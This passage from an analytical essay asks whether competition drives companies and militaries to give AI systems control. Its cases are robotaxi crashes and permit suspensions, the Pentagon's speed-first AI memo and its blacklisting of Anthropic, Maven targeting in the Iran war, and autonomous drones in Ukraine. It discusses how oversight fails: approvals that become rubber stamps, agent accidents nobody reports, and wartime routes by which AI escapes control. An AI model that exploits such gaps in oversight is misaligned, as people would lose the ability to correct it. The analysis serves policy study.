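The access was easy to withdraw. Uber took its cars off the road the day after the crash, and the governor suspended its testing a week later. That December, Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh with two employees in each car, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. In December 2020 it sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, another self-driving company. Automotive World linked the sale to Uber's efforts to become profitable.

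### Cruise loses its permit

Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled, went further than Uber by carrying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Cruise had lost nearly $6 billion since the end of 2019, and GM expected it to bring in $1 billion in revenue by 2025 as the service spread beyond San Francisco, according to Fortune (2023). In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission allowed both Cruise and Waymo to expand their driverless services in the city. Within days a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked the company to halve its San Francisco fleet.

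On October 2 a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, then moved forward 20 feet with her trapped underneath, causing serious injuries. Its software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car began to pull over. A human driver might also have hit her, but would probably have known she was under the car.

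Cruise met regulators the next morning. According to Cruise's statement, the DMV later said the company had not disclosed the second movement. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired, found that Cruise's staff had not set out to mislead anyone. It blamed technical problems, poor judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to officials, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Staff had relied on the video to show what happened, but the connection was unreliable and they had not mentioned the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report with the federal safety regulator, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

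It is harder to establish how far competition drove Cruise's expansion. Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the law firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. The report therefore cannot show whether GM pressed Cruise to grow faster. The revenue target gave both companies a reason to hurry, whether or not a rival operated in the same city.

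The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits on October 24, 2023, effective immediately. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) explains that the department can act at once when it sees an unreasonable risk to public safety, and that a suspension has no set length. The Utilities Commission also suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers. The DMV's order applied only to Cruise, as KQED noted, so Waymo kept driving. Cruise then withdrew its cars nationwide, and its chief executive resigned.

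Losing a permit hurts a company like Cruise far more than a fine does. After losing its permit, Cruise had to keep paying its engineers while its cars earned nothing and a competitor served its customers. The threat of suspension also deters a firm too poor to pay damages, while the threat of liability may not.

GM stopped funding its robotaxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. It cited an increasingly competitive market and the time and money needed to expand.

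### Waymo's record

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009. It started testing without safety drivers in Arizona in late 2017 and opened a driverless service to the public there in October 2020, but it did not reach a million driverless miles until early 2023. Its weekly rides then grew from about 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. By the end of March 2026 its cars had covered more than 220 million driverless miles, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles.

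The company compares its crash rate with an estimate of how often human drivers would crash over the same distance on surface streets in the same areas. It counts every crash of a given severity, regardless of fault. Waymo (2026) reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed and 82% fewer with any reported injury. The 94% reduction represents 47 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 for Waymo compared with 50 expected for human drivers.

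Hawkins reports that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. Companies must report crashes, but not miles driven, to the federal regulator, so the mileage in these comparisons comes from Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do. But the institute acknowledges in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* that it relied on mileage Waymo supplied voluntarily.

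Overstated mileage could not plausibly explain the whole difference. Waymo's serious-crash rate would match the human rate only if its cars had driven about 13 million miles instead of 220 million. The human estimate is less certain, particularly for minor crashes, because people often don't report them to the police. It also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it does not show how Waymo compares with a sober person in a new car. Waymo has not yet driven far enough to say much about deaths alone. Human drivers would have caused only two or three deaths over that distance, at the national average of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles.

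Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. The company could correct the fault by updating the whole fleet, but an error in an update would also reach every car.

### Tesla without a person in the car

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car to monitor the software. In January 2026 it began removing these monitors, and by August the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running without them, according to Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026). On November 2, Fort Worth became the seventh city where the service runs without monitors, after Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026). All seven are in Texas or Florida. 界面新闻's *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务已在美国8个城市运营* (2026) reports that the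 service as a whole operates in eight cities, including at least one in California.

Tesla said on September 3 that its cars had driven more than a million miles without a monitor, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). That increase averages roughly 100,000 miles a week. Waymo was already driving over 4 million miles a week earlier in the year.

A million miles is too few to show whether the service is safe. According to Waymo's figures, human drivers have a serious crash about once every 4.4 million miles. If the same rate applied in Tesla's cities, a fleet twice as dangerous as human drivers would still have about a 64% chance of completing a million miles without a serious crash.

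Tesla's published crash record is also hard to interpret. By early 2026 the company had reported 14 crashes in Austin, from a period when monitors were still in the cars, but it had withheld descriptions of the crashes as confidential business information. A crash count also means little without the miles driven and the severity of each crash. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened investigations in October 2024 and October 2025 into the version of the software that Tesla sells to car owners, who must supervise it. The first followed four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. The second concerned cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. The robotaxis run on related software, but neither investigation began with the robotaxi service.

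Tesla may also make its handover of driving to software harder to reverse. Its Cybercab has no steering wheel and could reach private buyers by the end of 2026, according to *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026). If a regulator suspended Tesla's self-driving software, the owner of an ordinary Tesla could still drive it, but a Cybercab would have to stay parked.

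### Did caution win?

Uber and Cruise rushed, and both later left the market. Waymo removed its safety drivers before either of them but then expanded gradually for about five years, and it now leads the market. A simple race to the bottom would have produced the opposite result. Kalanick was also wrong about what would happen to a company that fell behind, since Uber gave up its own technology and survived. In 2025 it began offering rides in Waymo's cars through its app in Austin and Atlanta. This counts against the premise that companies that hold back lose their customers, at least where they can buy or share the technology later.

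Besides the accidents, Uber and GM had business reasons to leave the robotaxi industry. Uber kept its self-driving unit for more than two and a half years after the Tempe crash and sold it while trying to reduce its losses. GM cited costs and competition. Cruise's suspension made both problems worse, but GM might have left even without it.

Waymo's caution may also be partly a result of its lead. It started years before its rivals, and its parent company, Alphabet, could fund it for a long period with little revenue, so it gave up less by waiting. Uber had the weakest technology and took some of the largest risks. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, which predicts that weaker teams take larger risks when each team knows only its own capability. If so, robotaxis show that a rich leader can be careful, but they give little reassurance about an industry where several companies are evenly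 matched. Tesla will provide a better test, because it is still operating and growing quickly.

The correction also came late. Uber restored the second employee only after a death, and California suspended Cruise only after a serious injury. Both accidents were terrible, but each was limited to one street, and the authorities could act before the next one. The same process would help much less with a failure that affected thousands of people at once.

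### Which of these conditions hold for software agents?

Officials were better able to act on robotaxis because crashes happen in public, each car belongs to an identifiable company, and officials in California can withdraw a permit.

Many people knew about the Cruise accident within hours, but the DMV did not understand the most important part of it until later. AI agents that run on computers are even harder to observe. An owner will probably notice a deleted database, but may never find out that an agent has sent private files to a stranger. No general rule requires the people and companies that use agents to report such accidents, although California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. No one publishes an equivalent of miles driven, such as the number of actions agents take, so outsiders could not calculate an accident rate even with a full list of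 accidents.

Ownership is clear when a company runs an agent on its own systems, as Amazon did in the AWS outage. It is less clear when someone downloads OpenClaw, connects it to another company's model, adds a skill written by a stranger and gives it a digital wallet. Researchers studying x402 payments had to infer which wallets belonged together. Several parties may have contributed to an accident, and each can blame the others.

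The condition that general-purpose agents most clearly lack is a permit requirement, since nobody needs a permit to run an agent on their own computer. A model supplier can close an account and a bank can cancel a card number, which takes away part of an agent's access. But these companies also earn money from the agent's use, and the user may be able to switch to a competitor. No supplier can turn off an agent that runs on a model its owner has downloaded.

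Agents doing work that already requires a licence are a partial exception. A regulator can restrict a licensed broker, bank or doctor whether a person or an AI agent made the mistake. Licensing the activity avoids having to register every agent, but it doesn't cover most of what people use agents for.

Even where robotaxis need a permit, regulators could find it harder to suspend one once many people depend on the service. When California suspended Cruise, passengers could take a Waymo, a bus or a taxi with a human driver. Suspending Waymo today would disrupt hundreds of thousands of journeys a week, and officials would have to consider that people might have more crashes if they drove themselves. No American regulator has yet had to withdraw a robotaxi service on that scale.

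## Access to weapons: the Pentagon's AI strategy and the dispute with Anthropic

The argument about competition is most persuasive for weapons, because a country that falls behind may lose a war. In early 2026, Anthropic wanted to keep two restrictions on the US military's use of its Claude models, and the government responded by declaring the company a risk to national security.

### A strategy built on speed

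On January 9, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, adopted an AI strategy set out in a six-page memo from its secretary, Pete Hegseth. Hegseth calls military AI a race that will last for the foreseeable future and orders the armed forces to become "AI-first". He argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

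Hegseth does not define alignment. AI researchers would take him to mean systems that do not reliably do what people want. But elsewhere in the memo, "aligned" and "aligns" describe policies that agree with one another, so he may have meant that the Pentagon should not wait for all its offices to agree. Either way, he puts speed first, and most of the memo sets out procedures for achieving it.

The memo sets up seven projects, each with one accountable leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration due within six months. Agent Network develops AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies, which compete to find and spread new ways of fighting with and against AI. A third project aims to turn intelligence about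 enemy technology into weapons within hours, and a fourth gives three million civilian and military staff access to AI models. The memo's public text does not specify which steps of the kill chain an agent may take without human approval, and its annexes are classified.

The Pentagon's AI office has to measure how fast each project deploys its systems, how much people use them and how they affect missions. Future funding depends mainly on use and mission effect, and military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose money. None of the memo's measures counts errors or accidents. A system that often struck the wrong target would presumably score badly on mission effect, but rarer failures might not show up. Chinese districts that counted running agents created a similar incentive.

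Hegseth also wants the Pentagon to use the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. He lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the Pentagon must eliminate "blockers", along with security authorisations, contracting and hiring. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth is explicitly ordering the Pentagon to shorten checks because of rivals, which is what we would expect if the argument about competition is right. The order is weaker evidence that any particular check has gone. It does not abolish testing, and some of the Pentagon's procedures may well be needlessly slow.

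### The case for moving first

If one army's software can find and strike targets in minutes while its opponent needs hours, the slower side may lose most of its equipment before it can adapt. Delay also endangers soldiers, since a model that could have warned them of an attack cannot do so while it is still being tested in a laboratory. Frontier models improve so quickly that an army that tested each one for a year would always be fighting with old ones. Field use can also expose faults that laboratory tests miss, as Microsoft said when it released its Bing chatbot early.

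This argument depends on a rival being close enough to overtake the United States, and on an early advantage lasting. Hegseth names no rival in the memo and writes that the United States already leads. A country with a lead has time for more testing, as Waymo did among robotaxi companies. Commanders also have reason to reject an unreliable weapon, because it may fail in battle or hit their own side. Publicly declaring that speed wins also gives other countries a reason to hurry, so the American lead might not grow.

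### Two uses that Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed account of what followed, most of which neither side disputes.

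In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In his January memo, Hegseth extended the demand to every AI contract, ordering officials to add "any lawful use" wording within 180 days.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive gave a separate reason for each refusal. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei thought the law had not caught up with this. He wrote that weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough for them. The Pentagon had not accepted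 Anthropic's offer to work together on improving reliability.

The Pentagon saw the dispute as one over military command. It said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that it would not let a supplier insert itself into the chain of command by restricting lawful uses. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in an operation abroad, which made him doubt that the software would keep working in a crisis. Press reports linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic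 did not object to that use.

On February 24, the day Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause, Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If he refused, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. Amodei replied that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

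Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and in early March he formally designated it a risk under two laws. Talks still continued, and on March 4, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract wording and wrote that they were "very close".

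### OpenAI takes the contract

Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced that it would supply models for the military's classified networks, as Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* recounts. OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it shares Anthropic's two limits and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. But the two companies' terms work differently.

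| Subject | Anthropic's terms before the ban | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Permitted uses, with specific prohibitions | "All lawful purposes" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The model may not independently direct weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
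| Enforcement | The contract only | The contract, OpenAI's own filters, and OpenAI staff with security clearance |

Anthropic could not technically enforce its limits, because it could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor block any use. OpenAI runs its models in the cloud and controls its own filters, so its claim to have better safeguards has some merit. OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, and its agreement does not cover such use. However, a model in a data centre could still help choose targets for people or other software to attack.

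OpenAI's clause on weapons applies only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules in force when it was signed, so a later, looser policy would not apply. If the two sides disagreed about this, OpenAI could end the contract, but by then it would be in a dispute with the Pentagon, as Anthropic was in February.

The wording about purchased data came on March 2, after OpenAI's staff and the public criticised the deal. It covers the practice Amodei had described in his statement. Anthropic's refusal therefore seems to have affected OpenAI's terms, even though Anthropic lost the work.

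On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up that makes open models. Michael said it was irresponsible to rely on any one partner, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The limits in these agreements are mostly secret. In July, Senator Warren's office wrote in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about them.

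### How replaceable is one supplier?

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had "many other vendors" that had never raised such concerns. A buyer with many vendors needs only one willing supplier. Suppose five companies could provide an equally good model, and each had an independent 90% chance of insisting on a certain limit. The buyer would have about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of finding a supplier without the limit. With ten companies, the chance would be 65%. A restriction that each company is likely to insist on can therefore easily fail unless a common rule binds them all.

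Replacing Claude was harder than finding another company to sign. In March, Pentagon users who already relied on Claude in their daily work warned that replacing it could take 18 months, three times the period Trump had allowed, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026). The National Security Agency was also reportedly using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong cyber capabilities, despite the ban. This apparent dependence gave Anthropic more bargaining power than Hegseth's remark implied. In his memo, Hegseth orders officials to buy modular systems whose parts they can replace quickly, which would reduce that power in future.

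The episode supports the premise that those who hold back lose customers, but the pressure on Anthropic was political more than competitive. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic says its designation as a risk has cost it billions of dollars in business. Most of the threatened loss came from the government's attempt to stop other agencies and contractors from dealing with the company. A customer that simply preferred another supplier would have cancelled the contract, which Anthropic had offered to make easy.

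### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, but ruled on August 27 that the measures against Anthropic were illegal. The law behind the first designation concerns an "adversary" that might sabotage or subvert a military system. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

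On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the second designation. The designation rests on a 2018 law about government purchasing that covers "any person" who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work. The majority held that the supplier's motive does not matter. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. Hegseth's 30-day rule adds to this problem because replacing models more often makes the Pentagon depend more often on its suppliers' latest training decisions.

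Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, worried that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. A month earlier, Thayer (2026) had similarly argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin's decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a vital system reserves control over lawful uses. An army does need to know what its equipment will do, but changing suppliers does not remove that uncertainty. At a hearing in May, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", which is as true of OpenAI's models as of Claude.

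The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the 2018 law was aimed at deliberate deception and did not cover a company that openly enforces its contract. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. If the ruling stands, every company that sells AI to the Pentagon will have more to lose by limiting how the Pentagon uses it.

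Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws. But the courts disagree about why the government acted. Lin found that the government was retaliating against criticism, while the appeals court found that it excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term.

On October 13 Anthropic petitioned all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in the petition that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic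 PBC v. United States Department of War*. Until a court decides otherwise, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its supply chain.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The military used Claude on classified networks through Maven, a system run by the data company Palantir that combines intelligence and helps officers find targets. The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 to analyse drone video. Google worked on it at first, but after employees protested, it decided in 2018 not to renew its contract. Other companies continued the work, an early example of how little one supplier's refusal may change. In 2026 Google was among the eight companies cleared for classified networks.

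The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, the day after Trump's ban on Anthropic. Maven reportedly helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. People could still have checked the targets at that rate. Seven reviewers working around the clock could have divided up 1,000 targets and spent ten minutes on each, and planners may have examined many before the war began. The quality of the review depends on how many people took part, how long they spent, and whether they had information that could have shown a mistake.

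One strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Maven was reportedly still running Claude at the time. The Pentagon had not released its findings on the strike by November 26, so it is unclear whether software proposed the school as a target, whether Claude was involved, or what the people who approved the strike knew.

Such a disaster can happen without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after analysts relied on old maps and databases. A faster system would repeat errors in its data across more targets and leave people less time to notice them.

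Human approval may not prevent such an error. Officers who are short of time and trust the software could approve whatever it proposes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe this problem among users of AI agents, whose bad approvals usually do much less harm.

There is less evidence that rivalry explains the pace of the strikes. Iran was not close to matching American military AI, and an attacker has always had reason to hit many targets before the enemy can move or hide them. Competition with countries stronger than Iran may explain why the Pentagon built and expanded Maven, but a military without such rivals might have used it against Iran in the same way.

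### Jamming in Ukraine

In Ukraine, enemy jamming puts direct pressure on both sides to hand control to software. Pilots steer small attack drones by radio, and jamming often breaks the connection as a drone nears its target. Software can then follow the target the pilot chose and finish the attack, but the pilot can't call off the strike if a civilian appears after the connection is lost. A side that refused to use such software would lose more drones for each successful hit.

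Jamming encourages this handover but does not make it unavoidable. Both armies also fly drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. The cable lets the pilot keep control until impact, but it adds weight and can snag or break.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites a September 2025 Wall Street Journal report that some Ukrainian units had, for much of the previous year, attacked with groups of drones whose software coordinated the strikes under limited human oversight. This was the first known routine use of swarm technology in combat. A researcher at RUSI, a British defence think tank, noted that the technology fell short of what many people would call a full swarm, in which hundreds of drones move together autonomously.

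### Do smaller wars lead to riskier access?

Most research on AI and war concerns conflict between great powers. Kempkey and colleagues suggest three ways that other wars, including civil wars and proxy wars, might also make loss of control more likely.

First, a government that is losing a war may rush to deploy an AI system before anyone has made it reliable. Second, a state in a long war may run short of experienced officials and let AI systems take over intelligence, coordination and decisions. That would give a system with harmful goals more information and power, with fewer people watching it. Third, failures are harder to correct in a war zone. Outsiders may not learn of a problem or be able to tell what caused it, and there may be nobody with both the authority and the physical access to shut the system down.

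Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their work. They made rough estimates for terrorism and for war between great powers but not here, because they found little direct evidence of how conflict affects the risk. All three routes also require smaller states or armed groups to obtain AI systems capable enough to escape control. The Ukrainian drones show that a country at war will accept less human oversight, but a drone that follows a chosen target is far less capable than such a system.

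War could also make armies more cautious, since an unpredictable system can cause a military or political disaster. Much depends on whether safer AI is slower or less capable, because if it isn't, an army has no reason to skip safeguards. Kempkey and colleagues are also unsure whether smaller wars would add much to the existing pressure from ordinary competition over AI.

### Limits that remain

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023 and which OpenAI's contract cites as the current standard. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires rigorous testing in realistic conditions. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive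 this review if there is an urgent military need.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every strike. "Appropriate" human judgment may mean deciding on one target, or deciding to let a defensive system shoot down every missile that enters a certain area. This flexibility makes the rule workable for very different weapons, but the military could also hand a lot of control to machines and still comply.

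Hegseth does not mention the directive in his January memo, but he orders officials to align all existing AI guidance with the new strategy. The directive is Pentagon policy, not a statute, so he could change it himself. As the memo is worded, the Barrier Removal Board could also waive parts of the directive, including tests required for future weapons.

Other limits are harder for one official to remove. The laws of war require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, whatever tools they use. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the closest the two strongest competitors have come to a common rule, but it covers only nuclear weapons, and neither side can check that the other is following it.

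Congress could write the requirement for human judgment into law. The Pentagon could then no longer avoid it by changing suppliers, and companies would not have to defend it in each contract. Such a law would not bind other countries, so it would not address Hegseth's main argument for speed.

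## Companies that hold AI agents back

The Pentagon's leaders ordered their staff to hurry. Most businesses have no such orders, and in 2025 and 2026 most gave AI agents little or no access. This fits poorly with the argument that competition forces companies to hand over control. If that were true, companies that wait should lose customers to those that don't, yet few companies report that AI has changed much.

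*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the fullest argument for expecting restraint. They count even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as normal, because people took decades to put them to full use and kept control of them.

### Why companies might keep control

A company can get a new AI model on the day it is released, but its staff need time to change how they work and to learn what the model gets wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with electricity. Factories gained little from it for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, until owners rearranged whole buildings around production lines. They also cite a study that found 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but so rarely that it accounted for 0.5% to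 3.5% of working hours.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that adoption will be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. It cites a review of about 50 uses of prediction software in decisions about people, such as estimating who will commit a crime, most of which relied on decades-old statistical methods. More complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. A sepsis detection tool from Epic, a hospital software company, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors having already diagnosed the sepsis it was supposed to detect.

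Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that companies will want control for commercial reasons, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." Managers will be tempted to let AI do whole jobs, but this will make errors harder to see and correct, and the cost of those errors should hold managers back. To control a system, a company can, for example, give it only the permissions its task requires, monitor what it does, stop it automatically when it passes a limit, and make its actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI in these ways.

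Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competition has often made companies careless. American meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat operators all cut back on safety when other people were harmed and customers could not judge the danger. Regulation and liability ended those races, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same remedies to work for AI, one industry at a time. They cite robotaxis as an encouraging example, because Waymo outlasted less careful rivals, and social media as a discouraging one. TikTok's success pushed competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and researchers still dispute how much harm those algorithms do. Harm from an AI agent that leaks files unnoticed would likewise be harder to establish than harm from a car that hits a pedestrian.

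Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI, where the evidence for a deployment race is strongest. They also concede that a rule requiring human approval for every action will usually turn into a rubber stamp or lose to "a less safe solution". They therefore agree with the competition argument that this check will usually fail, but think companies will replace it with better ones.

Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position in November 2026, with Rishi Bommasani, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will change more slowly and so set the pace. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers.

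They do not want to preserve every obstacle, however. They criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and want to find out whether regulators could speed up drug testing. They would therefore like to shorten some of the delays that now slow the handover of decisions to AI.

### What business surveys count

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that had used it for any business function rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, it reached 40.7% (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). British government surveys found an increase from 16% to 32% in a year (Ingham, 2026, *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use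 AI, government survey finds*).

Other sources give much higher figures. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of businesses in a sample from the payments company Ramp paid for an AI product in September 2026, though Ramp's customers may not be typical. Surveys that give large employers more weight also produce higher figures. The Federal Reserve (2026) lists one such survey that reached 78% in late 2025, when the Census Bureau's figure, based on a count of firms, was 18%.

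Most of this use was limited. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, based on the Census data, found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer of the 15 business functions listed in the survey. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds regularly used AI themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

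Job cuts would make a handover harder to reverse. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) cites a Census Bureau survey, conducted between November 2025 and February 2026, in which 95.7% of firms reported that AI had not changed their number of employees. This is only limited reassurance, because most firms did not use AI. Only 2.0% had cut jobs because of AI, but if all of them were among the 18% that used it, about one user in nine had done so. Slightly more firms had added jobs.

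The sector figures only partly fit the essay's prediction. In May 2026, 33.9% of finance and insurance firms used AI, compared with 19.8% of all firms, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. By October, health care was also above the average. Regulation has not kept AI out of these industries, but it may have kept AI out of their riskiest decisions. The survey would not show this, because it counts a bank that uses AI to reword letters the same as one that uses it to approve loans.

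### Few agents, on short leads

Agents make up a small part of these totals. In the British survey of 2025, 7% of the businesses that used AI had agents, according to Aktagon's *UK AI Adoption Research* (2026). That was about 1% of all businesses, since only 16% used AI. Larger companies were further ahead. In mid-2025 the consulting firm McKinsey found that 23% of its respondents' organisations were expanding their use of agents somewhere in the business and another 39% were experimenting. No more than 10% were expanding their use in any one business function. Better agents have appeared since both surveys.

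The best evidence on approval rules comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), for which Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents and studied 20 projects in detail. They found that 68% of agents in regular use took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Developers kept the agents simple to control them, and named reliability as their biggest problem.

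Surveys of senior management are less informative about these rules, because a company could hold an executive accountable for AI and still let its agents act without approval. KPMG found that 64% of British organisations, and 54% worldwide, held a top executive accountable for AI, according to The Datatech Times' *KPMG* (2026).

Some companies have gone back to using people for work they had given to AI. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, doing the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person. In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 jobs because a voice bot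 had reduced the number of calls. The staff union said calls were increasing, and the next month the bank apologised and withdrew the cuts.

Both companies acted to save money, and neither blamed a particular rival. They could change course fairly cheaply because experienced people were still available. The research company Gartner predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear benefits or poor risk controls. The forecast combines projects that don't work with projects that work but are too dangerous.

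### Insurers that exclude AI

Insurers can make a company more cautious by refusing to pay for its agents' mistakes. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI from some policies. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusion. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

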